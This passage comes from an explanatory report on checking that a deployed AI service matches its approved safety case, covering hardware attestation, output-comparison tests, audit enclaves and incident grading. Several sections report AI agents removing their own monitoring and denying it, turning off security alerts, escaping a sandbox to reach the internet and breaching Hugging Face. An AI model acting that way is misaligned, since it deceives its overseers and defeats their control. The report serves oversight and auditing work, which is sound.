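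This version is a closer precedent for the example cluster, because one company answers for the software while another owns the machines. Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. Attestation of components that could leak user data must rely on at least two independent hardware vendors, so a flaw at one vendor isn't enough to defeat the check. Apple also requires that outsiders be able to inspect everything from the firmware to the application. It said it would phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026, so anyone relying on the Google version should check that all of them are in place.

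In July, Apple revised its security guide to name eight design principles, according to ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide* (2026). One of them, "non-targetability", means that an attacker can't single out a particular user's requests. An AI regulator could borrow this principle as a defence against the Volkswagen problem, because if the operator's routing software can't identify the auditor's requests, it can't send them to a better server.

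Apple also publishes an independent examination of the service's controls, most recently for a period ending in April 2026. It covers security, processing integrity and confidentiality, but not whether the models' answers are safe.

Apple built the service for privacy, so an operator could copy only part of it for a safety case. The service doesn't store requests, and nobody at Apple can read them. But the safety case for the example cluster relies on log samples and on staff who watch for misuse. The cluster's operator would have to run the monitoring inside the attested software and let it release only alerts and a small, approved sample of conversations.

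Google announced Private AI Compute, a similar system for its Gemini models, in November 2025, and Meta has built one for AI features in WhatsApp. Both also focus on keeping users' data private. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, have described how a developer could keep data encrypted except on servers that prove themselves trustworthy. The same tools could protect a model's weights from theft. Irregular presents this work as a step towards future deployment, so the work doesn't show that Anthropic's public service runs this way.

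### Why the same model gives different answers

Attestation requires suitable chips and the operator's cooperation. Checking the model's answers depends less on either, but it is not easy because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

One reason a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt is that it is designed to choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the token with the highest probability.

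The other reason is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 at each step and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order in which an AI chip adds numbers depends on its design and on how many other requests it is handling, so a busy server can produce slightly different numbers from a quiet one. If two tokens have nearly equal ratings, this can change which one the model picks, and so the rest of the answer.

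*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. The engineers who ran it also showed that special software can remove most of this variation if the hardware and software stay fixed. The operator of the example cluster could use such software for supervised tests, but a check of ordinary traffic has to tolerate some harmless differences.

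### Comparing answers from outside

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only samples of text. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the public service, then compares the two sets of answers. Let S be the average number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test calculates:

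D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(public, public) − 2 × S(trusted, public)

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. To decide how large D must be to count as a difference, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets from the trusted copy and records how much D varies by chance.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used sets of 250 answers, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts, with up to 50 tokens per answer. With a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across several kinds of compression and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as AI-generated). When a model had been given additional training, with a single pass through 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time. A harder version compared characters instead of tokens, because many services return only plain text.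 It detected every substitution of an unrelated model, but only 75 percent of swaps between the large and small versions of Llama 3.1, the kind of swap an operator trying to save money would probably make.

In the summer of 2024, they then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each being one model offered by one provider. The endpoints covered nine providers and four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and some were further from those weights than an entirely different model would have been. Each audit cost less than $1. Liang co-founded one of the nine providers, Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says nobody shared the research with any provider before publication.

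A positive result doesn't show what changed or why. The provider may have compressed the model to save money or made an honest mistake in its settings. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", services that claim to resell access to well-known models. It found that one provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed statistically from the official ones on mathematics and science questions. The paper also notes that a negative result doesn't prove a match. The test covers only the prompts that the auditor sends, so the provider may serve a different model to other users.

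For the example cluster, reviewers could collect several thousand answers under supervision on the day of approval and use them as the trusted set. Auditors could then run the test without handling the weights. They would need to keep the prompts secret. They would also need to test each server separately, because if thirteen of the 1,250 servers ran the wrong model, only two or three of 250 randomly routed answers would come from them, too few for the test to detect.

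### Repeating a sample of the work

An auditor who can use the approved weights can check much more closely by feeding a finished answer back through the model. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one at a time.

In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server saves a small record of the model's internal calculations. For every 32 new tokens, it takes the 128 largest numbers from the model's last internal layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The auditor later repeats the calculation and compares the numbers. The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least.

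In tests by Ong and colleagues, up to 28 of the 128 numbers failed to match when an honest server used different software, while the limit for passing was 38. When they secretly changed the system prompt, at least 67 failed to match, even with a short added instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in tests of different models, prompts and levels of numerical precision. Saving the record took about 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. By comparison, Ong and colleagues estimate that one form of full mathematical proof would take about 23 days to generate for a single 2,000-token answer.

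If the example cluster's answers averaged 512 tokens, these records would take up about 200 gigabytes a day, which is manageable. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using the method while training a model on computers that the organisers didn't control. Checking answers was up to 100 times faster than generating them. The organisers could check just a random selection, because participants didn't know which answers would be checked and lost rewards if they failed a check.

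Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt, slight additional training and some kinds of compression are harder to detect. The records also show only that the approved model could have processed the answer, not that it wrote the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues address this second weakness by checking how the server chose each token. The model gives every possible token a rating, r. The software adds a random number, g, multiplied by the temperature, T, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. For each token, the auditor calculates:

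gap = (r + T × g for the auditor's choice) − (r + T × g for the server's choice)

The gap is zero when the auditor and the server choose the same token, as they did more than 98 percent of the time with an honest server. Rounding causes a few small gaps, while a wrong model, temperature or seed causes more or larger ones. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens.

The paper reports accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation of honest and faulty servers. With 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4 bits. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. A second version, which compares internal calculations as TOPLOC does, needed only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model, but it requires the server to save extra data.

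These error rates come from models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models are likely to be. The largest was also the hardest to check. When its servers used a mixture of chips, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, but it could when the auditor's equipment matched the server's. Karvonen and colleagues also found that one widely used software package caused differences about as large as those from a type of compression they were trying to detect. Someone has to decide whether such differences are harmless, so the reviewers should specify the permitted chips and software in the approved baseline.

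Checking 5,000 tokens from each of the example cluster's 1,250 servers would involve 6.25 million tokens, or about $19 of computing at an assumed $3 per million. The difficulty is access, because the auditor needs the weights, the complete prompts and the seeds. To avoid handing these over, the operator could provide a sealed reference server in its own building that returns only the scores.

Outsiders don't need seeds if they send prompts at temperature zero, although for an open model they still need its weights. This would catch most honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could serve the approved model only at temperature zero, much as Volkswagen's cars met emissions limits only in laboratory tests.

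### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes all three to the serving infrastructure and none to the model weights.

The first fault was in the routing. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached the wrong server was likely to return to it. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

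The second was a bad setting on the TPU servers used for Anthropic's own customers. From 25 August, Claude occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. Customers who used Claude through Amazon or Google didn't have this problem.

The third bug was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPUs. A change to how Claude chose tokens exposed this old bug, which sometimes discarded the most likely token. Whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The system could therefore behave differently when engineers examined it, although nobody had designed it to.

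A check of the weights would probably have passed throughout. Attestation might also have missed the routing fault, because each server could have been running exactly the software intended for it. Of 250 randomly routed test requests, about two would have been misrouted on 5 August and about 40 at the peak. If an auditor had sent all 250 in one conversation, the wrong servers might have answered none of them or nearly all of them, so test requests need to come from many separate sessions.

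Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its standard tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Staff also had no clear way to connect users' complaints with recent changes. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on its live systems. These faults affected the quality of answers, and Anthropic doesn't report any harm to safety. But the filter in the example cluster is also software running on AI chips, so a similar fault could lower its success rate without changing its version number.

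### What a model check misses

The table below lists parts of the serving stack that can change while the model stays the same.

| Part | Possible mismatch | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | One large customer has its own prompt, without the safety instructions | Read the complete text that reaches the model for a sample of requests |
| Filter | The version is right but the sensitivity is too low | Send borderline prompts that only the approved setting blocks |
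| Routing | Requests from one region bypass the filter | Send test requests from every region and kind of account |
| Tool permissions | A trial feature still lets the model send email | Ask the model to email a test address, and look for both the message and the tool's log entry |
| Monitoring | Conversations longer than a set length never reach the misuse monitor | Place a harmless signal late in a long conversation and wait for the alert |

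Auditors need three methods to cover all of these. The first is a configuration export, a copy of all the settings in force at a given moment. It should come from the running programs, because a settings file may have changed since a program last read it. It also has to include exceptions for particular customers, regions and experiments, which may be in a separate database. The auditor should choose the moment and watch the export, or have attested software produce it. An export can cover every server in minutes, but it doesn't prove that the system works the way the engineers set it up.

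Test requests sent through the production system can show which model and safeguards are being served. The auditor should send some of them from ordinary accounts it has opened and paid for, at different hours and on different price plans. The marked requests that the operator uses for its own checks aren't enough, because software could learn to recognise the mark. A working monitor should flag the auditor's account, so the auditor should agree the plan with one or two people at the company who can prevent an unnecessary police report, but tell nobody on the monitoring team.

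Test requests can find an unfiltered server much faster than a walkdown. If thirteen of the 1,250 servers bypass the filter and requests reach servers at random, 287 requests give a 95 percent chance of reaching at least one. If only one server bypasses it, the same chance takes about 3,750 requests, which a program could send in minutes. Sticky routing would raise both figures unless every request began a new session.

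The third method is to compare the logs. With thirteen unfiltered servers, the daily count of requests received would exceed the count of requests filtered by 520,000. But if the filter also logged 520,000 repeated attempts, the totals would match and auditors could miss the problem. Every request should therefore have an identification number that appears in the records of the network entry point, the filter, the model server, the monitor and the billing system, so that auditors can match individual requests as well as totals.

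Log comparison covers all traffic, including traffic between tests, but it depends on honest records. It also can't show that the filter correctly classified the requests it processed, so auditors still need the borderline prompts.

### Confidential audits

Many of these checks need information the company wants to keep secret, such as the weights or users' conversations. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can prepare for them. A secure enclave may let each side keep its secrets. It is a protected part of a processor whose memory the computer's owner can't read, and it can attest to which program it is running.

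OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the process. Each organisation placed its material on its own server, along with an invented version that the other could see. A researcher wrote the test using the invented versions. Both organisations then read and approved the code, and could confirm through attestation that the enclave was in the expected state. The real model and questions were encrypted and sent to the enclave, the test ran, and only the researcher received the results.

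The pilot used no secret material. It used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The whole process took 28 minutes. The transfer and test took 71 seconds, and reaching agreement took nearly all the rest, even with everyone on the same call. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which Anthropic currently withholds even from METR.

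Trask and colleagues say that enclaves slow AI chips by less than 5 percent. The example cluster's chips would cost about $175 million a year to run, so a slowdown of that size would mean losing up to $9 million worth of capacity a year. Continuous proof of what users receive would require running the whole cluster in enclaves, but an occasional audit would not.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) cited OpenMined's work with Anthropic and others as a sign that routine outside scrutiny was achievable. OpenMined was more cautious about the 2024 pilot, noting that neither side had used the enclave to protect anything confidential.

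A double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model came later, with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit, tested the model with unpublished prompts from the industry group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute then tested it with its own prompts. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. This is an advance, although Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models and there is no sign that the evaluators checked a live service.

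A perfect test inside an enclave doesn't solve the problem that Volkswagen exploited, because it proves which model the auditor examined but not which one serves the public. The serving computers therefore have to attest to the same fingerprint as the enclave. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that secure hardware run the safety tests and issue a proof of the results. When a user later sends a prompt, the answer would come with an attestation that the audited model produced it. A user who receives a harmful answer could give a regulator the prompt, the answer and both proofs as evidence that the audit had missed something.

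Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing, also argues for using the technology in evaluation and oversight, not only in privacy products. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but the Gemini test suggests that the idea is practical at a small scale.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, titled an August 2026 proposal *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*. In the example cluster, attested records would let the operator, the regulator and an independent group each compare the servers with the approved baseline, using the same evidence and without having to accept another's summary. They could settle whether every server had loaded version 4 of the filter, but they would still have to argue about whether one request in 100,000 is a realistic estimate of the danger, since hardware attestation cannot establish that.

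## What to do when the system no longer matches

When a check finds 12 of the example cluster's 1,250 servers running without the safety filter, the operator must quickly decide whether to keep serving users. It must then find the cause, repair the fault and tell the right people. No AI regulator appears to prescribe how to do this. OpenAI has a rule for pausing training runs, but the procedure below is a proposal based mainly on American nuclear practice.

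### From an alarm to a decision

1. Confirm the mismatch with a second method, and copy the live settings and logs before anyone changes them.
2. Find which claims in the safety case it undermines.
3. Decide whether the cluster, or part of it, may keep running.
4. Add temporary protection, such as a second filter or a block on risky tools.
5. Look for the same fault elsewhere.
6. Restore the approved state or seek approval for the new one.

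Confirmation needs a time limit, because staff can argue for hours about whether an alarm is real. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to check whether an alarm is false before they must pause, as Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. According to SecurityWeek, the rule covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a set level of capability. A public service may need a shorter limit, since the 12 servers would answer 10,000 unfiltered requests in half an hour.

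Staff should confirm the mismatch by checking the settings directly, not by relying on an AI agent's account of them. In early October, an OpenAI agent doing internal programming work removed its own monitoring module and then denied doing so, according to Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA*. Another agent turned off alerts to the security team. OpenAI concluded that both agents had interpreted ordinary programming instructions as permission to weaken the safeguards.

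Temporary protection is also a departure from the approved baseline, so the operator should test it and record it as an exception.

Editing the document is the quickest way to remove a mismatch, but it is acceptable only when the safety argument still holds. If a technician installed an approved type of server and typed the wrong model name, correcting the as-built record is enough. If the servers run version 5 of the filter and the baseline lists version 4, changing the baseline to version 5 removes the mismatch, but the safety claim still rests on tests of version 4. The operator has to reinstall version 4 or put version 5 through the screening test for changes.

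### Three judgements about a reactor fault

American nuclear regulation treats three questions about a fault separately: whether the equipment can still do its job, how serious the fault was, and whether the company's process for correcting problems works.

Nuclear plant operators decide immediately whether a safety system can still perform its required function. If it can't, the licence usually gives them a fixed time to repair it. At many plants, when one of two emergency diesel generators is out of service, operators must restore it within 72 hours or shut down the reactor. The approver of an AI safety case could set similar limits in advance, so that nobody has to negotiate them during an outage.

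NRC staff judge the seriousness of a finding later. On the agency's long-standing scale, a finding is green if the fault raises the yearly chance of reactor core damage by less than one in a million. White findings go up to one in 100,000, yellow findings go up to one in 10,000, and red findings are above that. The rating depends on how long the fault lasted as well as its size. When nobody knows when a fault began, analysts often assume that it started halfway through the period since the last successful test.

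Corrective action rules require the company to fix faults promptly and, for significant ones, to find the cause and prevent a recurrence. NRC inspectors check whether it complies.

All three questions arose at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless steel lining was holding back the pressurised water. No accident had occurred, but the NRC rated the finding red. Before the discovery, rust and acid deposits had repeatedly clogged the filters of the plant's radiation monitors, and staff had kept replacing the filters without finding the leak. Repairing the lid therefore wouldn't have been enough, because the company's process for correcting problems had also failed.

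An AI operator can restore a missing filter in a minute and still have a serious finding on its record if the filter had been missing for months. Three minor faults with the same cause may also be a sign that the operator's process for correcting faults is poor.

### Twelve servers without a filter

If traffic is spread evenly, the 12 servers handle 0.96 percent of the cluster's 50 million daily requests, so 480,000 requests a day bypass the filter. If the operator checks every 35 days and never misses a fault, the formula for detection delay gives an average of 17.5 days before this fault is found, during which 8.4 million requests go unfiltered. With a yearly check, the averages are 182.5 days and 87.6 million requests.

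Two claims in the safety case are affected. The claim that every request passes through the filter is false. The limit of ten harmful answers a day still holds, but barely. About 4.8 of the day's 500 dangerous requests reach an unfiltered server, and the filter misses about five of the others, for a total of 9.75 harmful answers. At 513 dangerous requests a day, the total would exceed ten. If attackers learned to send 50 requests a day straight to the unfiltered servers, the total would be about 59.

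What the operator should do depends on what the filter is for and what else stands between a dangerous request and a harmful answer.

| Purpose of the filter | Other safeguards | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping answers polite | None needed | Keep all the servers running and repair them within a few days |
| Blocking help with cyberattacks | None that act before the user sees the answer | Take the 12 servers out of service at once and keep the rest running |
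| Blocking help with cyberattacks | A separate filter on answers, which stops 90 percent of harmful ones and which staff have tested on all 12 servers | Remove the servers, or keep them for a few hours if removing them would cause an outage |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | A monitor that alerts staff after the user has the answer | Stop the whole cluster until a test has confirmed the filter on every server that will return to service |

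In the example cluster, which filters out help with cyberattacks, removing the servers that lost the filter is an easy choice because the remaining 1,238 would each take on only about 1 percent more work. The decision would be much harder if 600 servers had lost the filter, because removing them could cause an outage. A hospital or emergency service might depend on the system, so the operator would have to weigh the harm of an outage against the harm of unfiltered answers.

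The second filter in the table would cut the 12 servers' harmful answers from 4.8 a day to about 0.5. But the failed update may have removed that filter too, so staff have to test it on those servers before relying on it. A single answer about biological weapons might do irreversible harm, so the decision shouldn't be based on a daily average. Sending a test request to every server takes minutes, and a short outage would do little harm by comparison.

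The operator then has to find out what the unfiltered servers told people. It can run the saved requests through the filter. Suppose the filter wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000 and a person needs two minutes to read each flagged conversation. Reading the false flags from 8.4 million requests would take about 280 hours, and from 87.6 million, nearly 3,000. If nobody can establish when the fault began, the search must go back to the last successful check. With checks every 35 days, that could mean 16.8 million requests rather than the average of 8.4 million. An operator that deletes its logs after 30 days couldn't complete that search.

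The same fault may be present elsewhere. If the 12 servers were offline during an update, staff should check everything else that was offline that night, every update since then, and any other cluster that uses the same deployment tool. To test the repair, they can disconnect a server during the next update and confirm that it receives no traffic until its filter works.

### A severity scale for AI serving

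The illustrative scale below, which no regulator or company has adopted, uses the NRC's four colours to grade a mismatch by how many extra harmful answers it causes. Each mismatch gets the lowest grade whose limits it stays within.

| Grade | Extra harmful answers | Example | Tell the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 0.5 a day and 10 in total | One unfiltered server for 17.5 days: about 7 answers | In the next routine report |
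| White | Up to 5 a day and 100 in total | Twelve unfiltered servers for 17.5 days: about 83 answers | Within 72 hours |
| Yellow | Up to 50 a day and 1,000 in total | Twelve unfiltered servers for 182.5 days: about 870 answers | Within 24 hours |
| Red | More than 50 a day or 1,000 in total, or any answer that could contribute to mass deaths | No filter on the whole cluster for three days: about 1,500 answers | Within an hour |

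The limit of 0.5 a day equals the proposed threshold for a minimal change, and the limit of five equals the example cluster's whole margin. A regulator would have to choose different numbers for other harms, since 83 answers about guessing passwords are not equivalent to 83 answers about attacking a power station.

The operator shouldn't use the grade to decide whether to keep the cluster running. Twelve servers that lacked the filter for six months would produce a yellow finding, but the cluster could safely continue without them. If the filter failed on every server a minute ago, the failure would have done almost no damage yet, but the operator would need to stop the service immediately.

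### OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026

OpenAI's safety case for a training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. A gap in the network restrictions OpenAI had configured made the first assumption false, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The model sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*.

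Monitoring worked. Clubic reports that an alert went out less than 12 minutes after the chatbot's first reply, and a reviewer soon acknowledged it. But staff then took about two and a half hours to stop the run by hand. The August rule probably applied, and it allowed about a fifth of that time. The assumptions that OpenAI quoted from its safety case cover isolation and detection but not stopping the run.

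OpenAI abandoned training that model. It also paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break its own controls). It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the breach.

OpenAI had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it searched for similar faults, its red-teaming agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services and gained limited internet access through them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If the company had repaired only the gap that the model used, it would have restarted with several others open. OpenAI patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and informed the vendors.

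Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days. Models that learn to search now use a stored copy of the web, and OpenAI requires a simulated attack before each frontier training run, according to Clubic. In September, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale had asked whether the company would find the root cause or just apply a "Band-Aid". The changes go well beyond a single patch, but they don't show why staff hesitated for so long.

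OpenAI has also tested its expanded monitoring by replaying the Hugging Face attack of July. The new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. Even a response as slow as September's would have left time to stop the attack. But this was an easy test, because the engineers had already studied the attack when they designed the monitoring. A test on an incident they hadn't seen would be more convincing.

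Outsiders could verify very little of this. The times, the pause and the repairs all come from OpenAI's own accounts. The chatbot's operator might have records of the queries, but it doesn't appear to have confirmed anything publicly, and no one appears to have published an independent investigation of the September incident. The outside review of July's attack was also limited. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI set the review's terms, confined it to roughly the week of the breach and excluded a separate compromise of the company's own infrastructure. ITPro reports that Apollo Research's new agreement gives it access to records of interventions. If those records include times, Apollo could check how quickly staff now stop a run.

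### Who must be told, and when

The engineer responsible for the failed condition and the on-call staff need to know immediately. The inspector should receive the same alert automatically, so that the operator can't delay it while deciding what to say. The operator should then tell the regulator within the time set by the severity grade, and warn customers who rely on the filter and other companies that use the faulty software.

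An early notice will often contain mistakes. American nuclear rules deal with this by requiring a telephone report within eight hours and a written report within 60 days when a condition seriously degrades a plant's safety. An AI operator could similarly report the number of affected servers on the first day and the cause later.

The AI laws in force mostly require companies to report serious incidents, so the company might not have to report the 12 servers if nobody could show that they had caused harm. The EU's Code of Practice could still require the company to update its model report if the fault materially undermined its case for safety.

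In September, OpenAI adopted a voluntary system for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. Any employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it set no deadline for complex ones, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI published its account of the 20 September incident on the fifth business day. The system might not cover the 12 servers, because a missing filter is a fault in the company's configuration, not the model's behaviour.

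OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no explicit standard for such disclosures, and it was still working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. The company had admitted some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others made them public, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* in The Business Times. Those incidents left traces on other people's systems, but a missing filter might leave no evidence outside the company.

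### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. He alleges that July's attack was foreseeable because the company chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In the 31-page filing, he also alleges that OpenAI had deficient safety procedures and made misleading statements to consumers and the public (AFP in Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

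The state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law through misleading statements about safety and its agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It also alleges that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing created a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, civil penalties, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

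California's lawsuit against OpenAI comes close to alleging a departure from published safeguards. Bonta contends that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive because its practice was different, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The obvious published baseline would be OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which, with its Preparedness Framework, describes how the company manages serious risks. Press accounts of the complaint don't mention a claim that OpenAI broke a specific commitment in either document or violated California's frontier AI law, SB 53. Confirming that the complaint makes neither claim would require checking the complaint itself.

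OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK covered the case in November.

### Penalties and candid reporting

The lawsuit also shows how candour can hurt a company. The complaint puts the number of times that agents escaped OpenAI's control during testing at more than 80, a figure that it says the company itself gave to Bonta's office. Bonta then cited 80 incidents when he announced the case. OpenAI may not have volunteered all of this, since his office served it with an investigative subpoena in October. Still, another company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents at all.

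Penalties are still necessary, because a company that can report any fault without consequences has less reason to prevent the next one. Older industries reduce the conflict between punishing faults and encouraging reports by treating honest reporting differently from concealment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally doesn't fine a company for a minor violation that the company finds, records and corrects. In American aviation, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

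The discount for reporting a fault should depend on how likely outsiders are to discover it if the company hides it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an inspector or whistleblower will reveal it. A company that cares only about fines will report the fault if the penalty for concealing it is more than five times the penalty for reporting it. If the chance is only 2 percent, the penalty for concealing it must be more than fifty times as large. Random inspections and legal protection for whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery, so a regulator that has both can encourage honest reports without threatening enormous fines.

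A regulator should also avoid ranking companies by how many mismatches they report, because the company that searches most thoroughly would rank worst. It can instead compare the number of mismatches each company found on its own with the number inspectors found first. If the example cluster's operator reported 30 mismatches in a year and inspectors found one more, that would be better evidence of a working correction process than a year in which the operator reported none and inspectors found five.
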